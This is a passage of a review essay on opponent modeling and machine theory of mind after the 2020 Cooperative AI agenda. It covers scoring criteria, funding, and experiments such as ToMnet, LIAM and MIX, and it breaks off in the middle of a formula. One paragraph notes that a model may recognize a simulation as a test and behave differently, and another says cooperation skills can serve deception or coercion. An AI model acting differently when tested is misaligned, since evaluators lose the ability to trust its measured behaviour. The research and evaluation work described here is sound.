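# Did AI Learn to Understand Other Agents? Opponent Modeling and Machine Theory of Mind since the 2020 Cooperative AI Agenda

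## What the 2020 agenda asked for under "understanding"

Cooperative AI is a field of AI research that studies how agents can improve their joint welfare. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driver, a company, a trading program or a character in a computer game. Much of the field's work is on the ability to predict what another agent will do and understand why. Computer scientists usually call attempts to build this ability opponent modeling, which has its roots in the game theory of the 1950s. Psychologists have studied a closely related ability, theory of mind, since the late 1970s. Since 2023 the two lines of work have come together in a public argument over language models, the systems behind chatbots, which correctly answer many questions about other people's beliefs.

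The field's founding document is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda that eight authors wrote for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2020. It lists four capabilities that cooperation needs and illustrates each with self-driving cars. Understanding lets a car recognize that the driver alongside urgently wants to cross several lanes. Communication lets a car idling in a narrow parking lot tell the others that it is waiting for a space. Commitment lets a car make room for another with the assurance that the other will move along rather than stay in the lane. Institutions are rules for the whole population of drivers, such as congestion pricing. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and his co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. According to GovAI's web summary of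 the paper, the agenda led to the creation of a $15 million foundation for work on these problems.

### The definition

Dafoe and colleagues say an agent understands when it "adequately takes into account" predictions of what actions will lead to, predictions of what another agent will do, or the factors behind the other agent's behavior, such as beliefs and preferences. They don't quantify "adequately". They almost certainly mean understanding of other agents, since their list of capabilities describes it that way and mentions those agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities. But because the definition joins its items with "or", read literally it also covers an agent that predicts the results of its own actions and ignores everyone else.

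The agenda's definition also explicitly includes predictions made without reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program pursues a numerical reward and improves its policy by trial and error. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. The program may build an explicit model of its surroundings and plan with it (model-based learning), or it may simply come to favor actions that have earned reward before (model-free learning). Suppose a model-free driving program has learned to brake when the car ahead drifts toward its lane. It may contain no explicit forecast that the other driver is about to merge, but its policy still fits what other drivers do, and this counts as an implicit prediction under the agenda's definition. A habit that natural selection has produced without reasoning also counts. A critic therefore cannot dismiss a system just because it lacks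 an internal theory of other agents.

### A game that turns on understanding

The 2020 agenda gives the example of a small game between two researchers, Row and Column. Each picks a problem to work on, C or D. Column prefers C and would like Row to work on it too. Row is happy to work on either problem as long as Column does the same. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
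| --- | --- | --- |
| Row picks C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

C gives Column 1 if Row picks C and 0.5 if Row picks D, while D gives Column 0 either way. Column does better with C in both cases, so it can choose without predicting what Row will do.

Row does need an opinion about Column. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what the others do, and Row's best response is to match whatever Column picks. Let p be the probability, in Row's estimation, that Column picks C. Then Row expects:

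- from C: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.1) = 1.1p − 0.1
- from D: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

C is the better choice only if 2.1p exceeds 1.1, so p must be greater than 11/21, or about 0.52. A Row who knows nothing about Column and sets p at one half expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, and so picks D. Column picks C regardless. They end up with 0 and 0.5, when they could have had 1 each.

Now suppose Row can see Column's payoffs. Row sees that C is better for Column whatever Row does, so p rises to 1, or close to it, and Row picks C. Row doesn't have to be certain that Column is sensible, because slightly better than even odds are enough. The two researchers reach their best outcome without exchanging messages or making promises.

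Row could also arrive at C without thinking about Column's preferences. If the pair play the game a few hundred times, and Row tries both options and drifts toward whichever has given the higher payoff, Row will settle on C because Column always chooses it. By the agenda's definition, this Row understands Column too. But if a colleague with different tastes replaces Column, the Row who reasons about preferences can recalculate from the new payoffs, while the Row who learned by trial and error has to lose some rounds first.

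Knowing another agent's preferences is not always enough to predict what it will do. In the Stag Hunt, another of the agenda's games, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. As before, Row's best choice depends on p, here the probability that Column hunts the stag, and Row should join only if p exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. But Row may know Column's payoffs perfectly and still not know p, because Column's best choice depends on Column's guess about Row. Dafoe and colleagues propose communication as the remedy.

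Game theorists sort such situations by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. A mixed-motive game has elements of both. The researchers' game is, strictly speaking, mixed-motive, though it looks like a common-interest game because both players do best when both pick C. If Row has picked D and Column switches from C to D, Row's payoff rises from 0 to 1 while Column's falls from 0.5 to 0.

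The distinction matters to the agenda because AI's best-known successes had come in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where the players have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. They wanted more research on games where cooperation is possible.

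### World, behavior, preferences and recursive beliefs

The agenda divides understanding into four sub-problems. Understanding the world means knowing what one's actions will lead to, and for an agent on its own this is the whole problem. Other agents complicate it, but they can also help, because their actions reveal what they know. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who cannot see the crossing ahead but infers from the stopped cars in front that a pedestrian is there. The agenda's example is an investor and an entrepreneur who each hold part of the information about a possible business and are each too unsure to proceed on that part alone. If their interests agree, they can tell each other what they know. If not, each has reason to doubt what the other says, and they may have to rely on costly signals, which are actions too hard to fake. The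 standard example is getting a good grade in a demanding course.

Understanding behavior means predicting how the other agent will act and, above all, how it will respond. Game theory assumes much of this understanding. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so each strategy implicitly contains a correct prediction about everyone else. The agenda's example is tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. This invites cooperation, punishes defection, allows recovery after a mistake, and is simple enough for the other player to figure out. A game theorist might choose tit-for-tat for these reasons,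 but evolution might also produce it without any reasoning.

Dafoe and colleagues think reaching a cooperative arrangement is harder than sustaining one. Players who already cooperate can draw on experience, while players who don't must imagine the new arrangement together or find it by chance. In principle, knowing enough about the other player's strategy would be enough for both tasks. But most games allow too many strategies to search, players can't observe a strategy directly, and the other player may have reasons to disguise it. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that an agent often benefits from looking for the causes of behavior.

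Preferences are one such cause, and they decided the outcome of the researchers' game. They are hard to learn because people cannot state theirs completely, may not have full conscious access to them, and have a motive to misstate them when interests conflict. One technical approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's observed behavior to estimate the reward it seems to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward and producing behavior. In the usual inverse setting, the observed agent is indifferent to the observer or unaware of it. In a cooperative variant, the observed person wants to help the learner and may become a better teacher over time.

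Recursive beliefs are beliefs about another agent's beliefs, which may themselves be about one's own beliefs, and so on. The Stag Hunt already involves them, since Row has to guess what Column expects Row to do. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on to a sufficiently high level. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can handle at least seven levels of recursive belief, though they suggest that two or three may be enough in practice. They also note that deeper recursive reasoning can undermine cooperation and that knowledge of another agent's weaknesses is useful for coercion.

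### Theory of mind and the Sally–Anne test

Theory of mind means predicting or explaining an agent's behavior by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, as Leslie (1994) recounts. Dafoe and colleagues use it for the part of understanding that deals with mental states.

It is hard to show that anyone understands other people's beliefs. Bloom and German (2000) trace this difficulty to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrate it with a piece of chocolate in a basket. Someone who knows where the chocolate is, and who sees another person searching for food, may expect that person to look in the basket simply because the food is there, without thinking about the other person's mind. As long as people's beliefs are true, predictions based on their beliefs will usually match predictions based on the facts.

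A false-belief test distinguishes the two, because the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes. The best-known version comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted an earlier puppet play. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move, but a child who goes by where the marble actually is will choose the box. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from consistently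 wrong to consistently right on such tasks, typically in the preschool years.

The test is narrower than the agenda's list. It concerns one character's belief about one object, and the child only watches, has nothing at stake, and never has to act on the answer or interact with Sally.

### What researchers already had in 2020

Research on machines that model other agents was already decades old when the agenda came out, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) had surveyed it. The survey describes a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the agent, such as its next action, its goal or the class of behavior it belongs to. It traces the idea back to fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player takes the frequencies of the other's past moves to be the other's strategy.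 The term "opponent modeling" comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, but the modeled agent can also be a partner. The survey covers seven families of methods, from reconstructing a policy to recursive reasoning, and its list of open problems includes agents that change their behavior and agents whose actions the modeler can only partly observe. Inverse reinforcement learning was about twenty years old by the time of the agenda, and Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, had trained a neural network to recognize false beliefs in simple grid worlds. Cooperation had a new benchmark in Hanabi, a card game in which teammates see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints, so a player has to work out why a teammate chose a particular hint. Bard and colleagues found that learning agents played reasonably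 well with the partners they had trained with, though generally below the best hand-coded programs, and that the learned policies were extremely brittle with unfamiliar partners.

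## Turning the agenda into criteria that can be scored

Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to build training environments in which cooperative skills are "learnable, and measurable", but they didn't say how much skill would be enough. Their section on understanding describes four problems and points to existing work on them, but it sets no target score and names no benchmark that a system should pass. Anyone who wants to judge how far AI has come therefore has to choose the pass marks, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions from the same experiments.

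### The four tests

The tests below are an interpretation of the agenda. Dafoe and colleagues did not propose them, but its wording supports each one to some degree.

- Prediction: the agent correctly anticipates what another agent will do, or correctly infers a belief, a preference or a piece of information behind its behavior.
- Generalization: the ability holds up with unfamiliar agents or an altered task.
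- Use in action: the agent's own choices reflect what it has predicted or inferred.
- Joint benefit: the agents do better together because at least one of them understands another.

The criteria of prediction and use in action both come directly from the agenda's definition of understanding, which requires an agent to make predictions and take them into account when it acts. A driving program that correctly predicts that the car ahead will merge but still hits it passes on prediction and fails on use in action.

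Generalization isn't part of the definition, but it appears elsewhere in the agenda. Dafoe and colleagues contrast a narrow cooperative intelligence that is "brittle to changes" with the more general kind that humans developed. They also note that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, whose behavior can be as subtle as inching forward at an intersection.

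Joint benefit is the criterion with the least support in the agenda. Cooperative AI as a whole aims to improve joint welfare, but the definition of understanding does not require anyone to gain from it. A blackmailer, for example, may understand a victim very well. A failure to gain is also hard to interpret, because understanding alone may not be enough to produce a benefit, as in the Stag Hunt. A fair test therefore compares agents that have the ability to understand others with otherwise similar agents that lack it.

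In the game between Row and Column, a Row who sees Column's payoffs meets three criteria: prediction, because Row expects Column to pick C; use in action, because Row picks C; and joint benefit, because both players' payoffs rise. To test generalization, an experimenter could replace Column with another player who prefers D and see what Row picks in the first round.

One existing evaluation combines some of these criteria. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) define cooperative intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve mutual gains with many kinds of partner in many settings. Concordia is a simulator in which language-model agents act out written scenarios, such as haggling over a price or organizing collective action by workers. For a contest at NeurIPS 2024, entrants designed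 agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners. In some runs the entrant's agent made up most of the population, which tested whether its cooperation would last when uncooperative newcomers joined. In others it was in the minority and had to learn the local conventions. The protocol fixes in advance which strategies are cooperative and scores the share of agents that play them, so it doesn't need to compare one agent's welfare with another's.

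That measure covers both generalization and joint benefit. But a low score could mean either that the agent misread its partners or that it read them correctly and acted badly, which is a reason to keep the tests separate.

### The scorecard

The agenda's four sub-problems form the rows.

| Sub-problem | Prediction | Generalization | Use in action | Joint benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
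| The world | | | | |
| Behavior | | | | |
| Preferences | | | | |
| Recursive beliefs | | | | |

The first row counts only what an agent learns about the world from other agents' behavior. If it covered every kind of knowledge about the world, a good weather model would pass. The last row is wider than its name because it also includes ordinary beliefs, such as Sally's belief about her marble. The agenda has no separate sub-problem for these, and they fit best alongside beliefs about beliefs.

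Each cell takes one of four marks:

- Met: systems pass in several different settings, more than one research group has found this, and the experiments rule out simpler explanations such as memorized answers.
- Partly met: systems pass, but only in a narrow setting, with help that a real partner wouldn't give, or too unreliably to depend on.
- Not met: researchers have run a suitable test, and systems fail it or do no better than systems without the ability.
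- Not tested: nobody has run a test that could settle the matter. This is a gap in the evidence and not a failing mark.

Someone could reasonably accept a single convincing experiment as enough for "met", and some cells would then move up.

### Choices that could change the verdict

The agenda's definition includes implicit adaptation by trial and error, so requiring explicit reasoning would score AI against a goal that Dafoe and colleagues didn't set. They also describe a range of understanding from the empirical to the theoretical. A sports team that has learned through long training to move together is near the empirical end, and an agent that reasons its way to a new arrangement is at the theoretical end. A drilled team may struggle when a new player joins, but that weakness is already scored in the generalization column, so there is little reason to penalize it twice. Implicit adaptation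 therefore counts, and an action is evidence of prediction if it suits what the partner is about to do rather than what it has just done.

Any ability language models have to reason about other people counts as delivery on the agenda, even though it is largely a by-product of general training on huge amounts of text. That origin does make it poor grounds for giving the agenda credit. But Dafoe and colleagues wanted machines with certain capabilities and left open how to get them. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, has no reason to care where its skill at reading other drivers came from.

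Results from experiments without humans count here, with a note beside the score. The agenda explicitly covers cooperation between machines, and excluding it would remove most of the reinforcement learning experiments. The note is there because the ultimate aim is human welfare, and success among machines may be weak evidence of success with people. Dafoe and colleagues expected machines to cooperate with each other differently from humans, communicating faster and adhering more closely to rational decision-making.

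Competitive games are the hardest case. A poker player who reads an opponent well is predicting behavior, and the agenda mentions a technique from poker research that later improved algorithms in mixed-motive games. But in a two-player game of pure conflict, an agent can play a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so winning doesn't prove that it understood the opponent. Such games can count toward the first three columns if the experimenters measured the modeling itself and not just the wins. They can't count toward joint benefit, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

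Games of pure common interest are also limited as tests because they leave out agents with different objectives. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, a call for proposals from the charity that grew out of the agenda, the most important cooperation failures occur between such agents. On the joint-benefit criterion, a gain in a mixed-motive game is therefore stronger evidence than a gain between teammates.

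### Capability and propensity

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent that predicts its partner perfectly and then cheats has the capability to understand its partner but lacks the propensity to cooperate.

A low test score can reflect a system's propensities rather than its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model for measuring propensities and reports that including them improves predictions of how well a system performs. In one of its examples, a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that it communicates badly.

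Two agents that always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma will do well together even if neither understands the other, so a high joint score can mislead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from this kind of altruism, which any partner can exploit, and favors agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present. A convincing test of joint benefit should therefore include some exploitative partners.

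### Delivery and credit

A capability counts as delivered if it exists, and the agenda, or the people who funded work on it, get credit if they caused it to exist. Evidence for credit therefore has to address what would have happened without them. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies this standard to itself by giving priority to long-term improvements that would have been unlikely without its support. Its endowment comes from Macroscopic Ventures, and its trustees include two of the agenda's authors, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel.

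Several of its grants bear on understanding other agents.

| Researchers | Years | Grant | Connection to understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | 2021–2023 | £166,370 | Agents that take account of how others learn, and may influence it |
| Halpern, Cornell | 2023–2025 | $123,682 | A useful definition of intention, including shared intention |
| Jaques and Levine, Washington and Berkeley | 2023–2025 | $450,000 | A benchmark for language models that covers modeling other agents |
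| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | 2024–2025 | $500,000 | Models of how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| Vinitsky, New York University | 2024–2025 | $150,974 | Agents that quickly learn new partners' norms, conventions and preferences |

The four grants made in dollars total about $1.2 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation also paid for work on measurement. It gave $134,175 for a 2023 contest on cooperating with novel partners, which drew 672 submissions, and $347,424 for a Michigan project on metrics of cooperativeness that runs to 2026. These figures are a minimum. The first four rows of the table come from a list last updated on 19 December 2024. The fifth comes from a list dated 22 July 2025, where the Foundation noted that it had yet to publish four more grants from that year. The Foundation's blog index dates its grants page later than both lists, at 20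 April 2026.

A grant shows who paid for the research, but not whether it would have happened anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes its clearest claim to have made a difference about the Oxford lab, which it says used its money to add a first postdoctoral researcher and grow faster than it otherwise could have. As of March 2025, the Foundation was not claiming much credit for results. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) writes for the Foundation that many of the projects had not finished and that it was still early to judge their long-term impact.

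Credit may be especially hard to establish for preferences. The Cooperative AI Foundation generally doesn't consider work on aligning one artificial agent with one human, and much of the research on inferring what people want is of this kind. If machines have become good at working out what a single user wants, the Foundation's grants are unlikely to be the reason. It did give $233,264 to a Harvard project on learning the preferences of a whole group from their behavior.

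The Foundation's priorities have also changed. Capabilities and propensities were the two areas of especially high priority in its 2025 funding round, which had a deadline of 18 January 2025. Its call for definitions and metrics of cooperation-relevant capabilities is undated but belongs to that round. In the call, the Foundation asked how to measure these capabilities in the most advanced AI systems, and whether they are desirable at all, since many of them are also useful for deception or coercion. The field's main dedicated funder was still looking for definitions four years after the agenda, which suggests that researchers had not agreed on what to measure.

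In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a much larger fund for the safety of big populations of interacting agents. Its four areas are testbeds, the science of agent networks, infrastructure, and oversight, none of which is specifically about understanding other agents. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work on making individual agents more cooperative if the evaluation stops at single agents or pairs. It also excludes simple game-theory experiments with no credible route to realistic settings. Many of the experiments that belong on the scorecard would therefore fall outside this call. The funders also leave out topics that people are pursuing through other channels, so the exclusions don't imply that the problems are solved. The call's background, in the foundation's *Scaling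 AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the agenda as one of thirteen earlier works on which the current thinking builds.

Interest in machine theory of mind has also grown outside the Foundation. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Abrini, Smith and colleagues, 2025) collects papers from a meeting in Philadelphia on 3 March 2025, for which the organizers, ToM4AI, count 28 contributed papers. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60 submissions and more than 100 attendees at the second workshop, in Singapore on 26 January 2026. ToM4AI describes itself as a meeting point for cognitive science, machine learning and multi-agent research, and its account of how it began doesn't mention the agenda or the Foundation. The workshops are good evidence that the subject is active, but weak evidence that the agenda is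 the reason. Researchers also haven't settled what the subject is, and Alon and colleagues see a "ravine" between how scientists and engineers understand theory of mind.

### Common scoring errors

Hindsight is the hardest error to avoid, because anyone who draws up criteria in 2026 already knows many of the results. They might set a pass mark just below a famous score, or add a criterion that no reader in 2020 would have taken from the agenda. An enthusiast for language models might treat passing the Sally–Anne test as enough to show understanding, while a skeptic might require humanlike reasoning. Hindsight may also have influenced the four tests used here, especially the test of joint benefit.

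Another error is to treat a benchmark score as a capability, for example by concluding that a model "understands beliefs" because it "answers most of the questions correctly" when nobody has tried altered versions of the questions. Alon and colleagues recount that at the 2026 workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird urged computer scientists to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks. Even a well-designed simulation can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), this risk is greatest when the scenario is far from how people use these systems.

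Old failures can also be mistaken for current ones, usually because a paper is newer than the systems it tests. Smith and colleagues reported significant gaps in December 2025, particularly in scenarios that required persuasion or norm enforcement, but their agents had competed in 2024. The results are good evidence about those agents but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It would be just as wrong to assume that newer models have closed the gaps, or to read too much into a success in a simple game. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The scorecard should therefore list the system tested and the year of the test beside each mark.

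## Scoring behavior prediction: agents that learn models of other agents

ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2018, observes other agents moving around a small grid and predicts what they will do next. It takes no actions of its own.

### ToMnet

ToMnet consists of three neural networks. Suppose it is watching an agent it has never met.

1. The character network takes recordings of the agent's past episodes, turns each one into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The total summarizes what is stable about the agent, such as which object it likes.
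2. The mental-state network takes this summary and the agent's moves so far in the current episode. It produces another list of numbers, which can reflect what the agent has seen or is looking for at the moment.
3. The prediction network takes both lists and the current state of the grid, and gives a probability for each possible next move. It also predicts which object the agent will end up consuming and which squares it will probably visit.

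During training, ToMnet predicts what many agents will do and adjusts all three of its networks according to what they actually did. The networks learn what the agents have in common, so they need only a few observations of a new agent to predict the rest of its behavior. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every move and usually took the nearest object. After observing an agent make a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object on a new grid, wherever it started. After observing an agent take the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take a nearby one.

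Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on a narrow population of agents. For their main test on agents with their own neural networks, they trained 120 agents, combining three kinds of agent, four preferred objects and ten random seeds (starting points for training). One kind was blind, one could see a five-by-five window but had no memory, and one had both the window and a memory. The test set was 120 further agents that differed only in their seeds. ToMnet distinguished the three kinds and even separated the agents without memory into those that followed the left-hand wall and those that followed the right-hand wall, a difference its designers hadn't noticed. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, ToMnet made worse predictions about kinds of agent it had not trained on.

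Its best-known result comes from a gridworld version of the Sally–Anne test. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others. In the test, an agent sees the blue object it prefers but has to visit another square before going back to consume it. As the agent reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. If the swap happens within two squares of the agent, the agent sees it and becomes much less likely to return to the blue object's original location. If the swap happens farther away, the agent still heads there, as Sally goes to her basket. ToMnet's input included the entire grid, including the swap, but it correctly predicted that these agents would act on outdated information. It did so even when its training had included no swaps.

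A simple rule that distant changes affect an agent less than near ones could produce much of this. The effect ToMnet predicted did shrink gradually with distance, while the agents' real behavior changed sharply at the edge of their vision. But when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from each agent's past behavior how far that agent could see and adjusted its predictions to match, which a fixed rule about distance can't explain.

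ToMnet also needed a lot of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that it took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning this way would need 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day. The successors the review describes, such as CogToM in 2020, mostly used similar grids. CogToM replaced the neural networks with a psychological theory of how people make decisions from remembered instances, and it predicted agents' goals and routes accurately after fewer observations.

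ToMnet therefore provides good evidence of prediction and some evidence of generalization, but only to agents very similar to those it trained on. It provides no evidence for the other two tests. Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to build ToMnet into an agent that acts among other agents.

### Modeling an agent that is partly out of sight

ToMnet observes the whole grid, but an agent acting among others rarely can. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) asked whether an agent could model another using only its own observations and actions. They posted the paper six months before the agenda and published it at NeurIPS in 2021.

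Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM) trains an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the agent's own observations and past actions into a short list of numbers. The decoder tries to reconstruct from that list what the other agent is observing and doing at the same moment. Training compares the reconstruction with the truth, so it requires recordings of the other agent's observations and actions. The decoder is no longer needed after training. The agent's policy takes the encoder's output and the agent's own observations as input.

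In one of the test games, two agents each have to reach a landmark of their own color, but each can see only the other's color. They can exchange messages, which have no meaning at the start of training, and they share a reward for getting close to the right landmarks. In one episode, the LIAM agent was red, but by the seventh step its reconstruction indicated that it was blue, and it was heading for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how its partner reacted. After the tenth step, the reconstruction switched to red and the agent changed course. In this game, LIAM identified its own color and its partner's actions with over 90% accuracy after ten steps.

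Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM in a foraging game, where agents need each other's help to collect some of the food, and in a game where it played prey escaping from three predators. In all three games, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of an agent that could see everything the others saw and did than to those of an agent with no explicit model. This second agent had a memory, so it could still adapt to the others implicitly. That makes the comparison fair, and LIAM's advantage suggests that learning to reconstruct the other agent helped.

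Papoudakis and colleagues created ten opponent policies for each game and used the same ten for training and for the main tests, which is a weakness. In the color game, a rival method that only learned to recognize which of the ten it was facing did nearly as well as LIAM. The rival method fell further behind in the other two games, where the policies were harder to tell apart. LIAM also needs the other agent's actions to have some effect on what it sees. Otherwise, it can only learn an average of all the policies it might be facing.

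In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) did test on unfamiliar policies. They observed that the most useful thing to predict depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the opponent's next move, while a chess player also has to think about positions many moves ahead. Their system, MIX, has four encoders, which learn to predict the opponent's actions, its observations, future game states, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each encoder. As with LIAM, training requires privileged information about the opponents, but after training the agent uses only its own observations and actions.

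Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with three other modeling methods, including LIAM, and with an agent that had no opponent model. They tested each one against both training opponents and new ones in a simplified form of poker, a predator-prey game and a foraging game. Rewards were generally lower against the new opponents with every method, but MIX still matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. MIX also did best in a football game against six computer-controlled players, though it had trained with those same players.

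These results are encouraging, but the new opponents in the predator-prey and foraging games came from the same training method as the old ones, so they may not have been very unfamiliar. The agent without an opponent model also had no memory, although the one in the LIAM experiments did, so some of MIX's advantage may come from remembering earlier events rather than from modeling other agents. Opponent modeling also didn't always help. OMG, a method that predicts future states, did worse than having no model in one version of the predator-prey game.

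### When a model of the opponent pays off

Experiments like these usually report whether an agent with an opponent model beats one without it. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) examines when the model helps. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid and can see only a few squares around them. One map has five pieces of food clustered in the center, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Each piece is worth one point, which the agents split if they arrive together. Since the maps are symmetric, each agent's fair share, or game value, is half the food.

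The opponent model takes the learner's recent observations and produces a heatmap of the probability that each square is the opponent's destination. To label the training data, the program checks after each episode which food the opponent reached and marks it as the opponent's goal for the steps leading up to it. The learner receives the heatmap as an extra layer on its map of the surroundings. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the opponent model on recorded games first, because otherwise the learner came to ignore the heatmaps while they were still useless and never went back to using them. The baseline was an otherwise similar learner without the heatmap.

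On the map with scattered food, the agent with the opponent model obtained 95% of the game value when it could see two squares in each direction (thick fog) and 99.9% when it could see five (thin fog). The baseline obtained 77–88%. In these runs, the agents updated their estimates from three steps of reward at a time, which made training fairly stable. With one-step updates, the baseline often failed to learn properly, and all three of its training runs in thin fog ended at 37–46% of the game value, while the agent with the opponent model never collapsed.

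That leaves two explanations for the advantage. The agent may use the heatmap to anticipate its opponent, or the opponent model may improve training. To distinguish between them, Petran and Edelkamp set the trained agent's heatmap to zero. The table gives the agent's average lead over the baseline, in pieces of food, on the map with scattered food and with three-step updates.

| Opponent | Fog | Lead with heatmap | Lead when blindfolded |
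| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy forager, used in training | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager, used in training | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple forager, new to the learner | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple forager, new to the learner | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker, new to the learner | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker, new to the learner | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The blindfold removed the entire lead in five of the six cases, which suggests that the trained agent was acting on its predictions. With one-step updates, much of the lead usually survived, so the main benefit there was more stable training. The blindfold is an imperfect test because blanking the heatmap may confuse an agent that has always had one, as well as deprive it of information. Each result also comes from only three training runs, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

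The advantage almost disappears against the tracker, an opponent that sees through the fog and races to whatever food is nearest the learner. The tracker's goal depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows. The model also adds little on the map with dense food, where losing one piece matters little because another is nearby. A map of estimated food and opponent positions can also replace much of what the model provides. When both learners had such a map and played against the greedy forager in thin fog, the modeling agent's lead over the baseline learner fell from 0.96 to 0.04, with one-step and three-step updates taken together. In thick fog, a lead of 0.60 remained.

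The results against the simple forager are weaker evidence of generalization than they look. The learner had never played it, but the opponent model was trained on recorded games that included it. The learner's skill at using predictions carried over to a new opponent, but these results don't show whether the opponent model can predict unfamiliar types of opponent.

Petran and Edelkamp describe their games as constant-sum, meaning that the players' scores always add up to the same total. This is strictly true only if the players collect all the food, and against the tracker about half of it went uncollected. When all the food is collected, though, any extra piece for one agent is one less for the other. The experiment is therefore evidence on prediction and its use in action, but not on joint benefit.

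### Predicting how another agent will learn

LIAM, MIX, and Petran and Edelkamp's agent all faced opponents whose policies stayed fixed, but real partners change. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that theory of mind is a lifelong learning process and that approaches relying on one-off training will fail. That is a prediction rather than a finding, but fixed opponents do leave out an important part of the agenda's problem of predicting how another agent will respond.

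Opponent shaping addresses it directly. A shaping agent predicts how its own behavior will affect what the other agent learns, and chooses its policy with that in mind. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let θ1 and θ2 stand for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V1 and V2 be the total rewards the agents can expect. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ1 to increase V1(θ1, θ2), treating the other agent as part of the scenery. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase:

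V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

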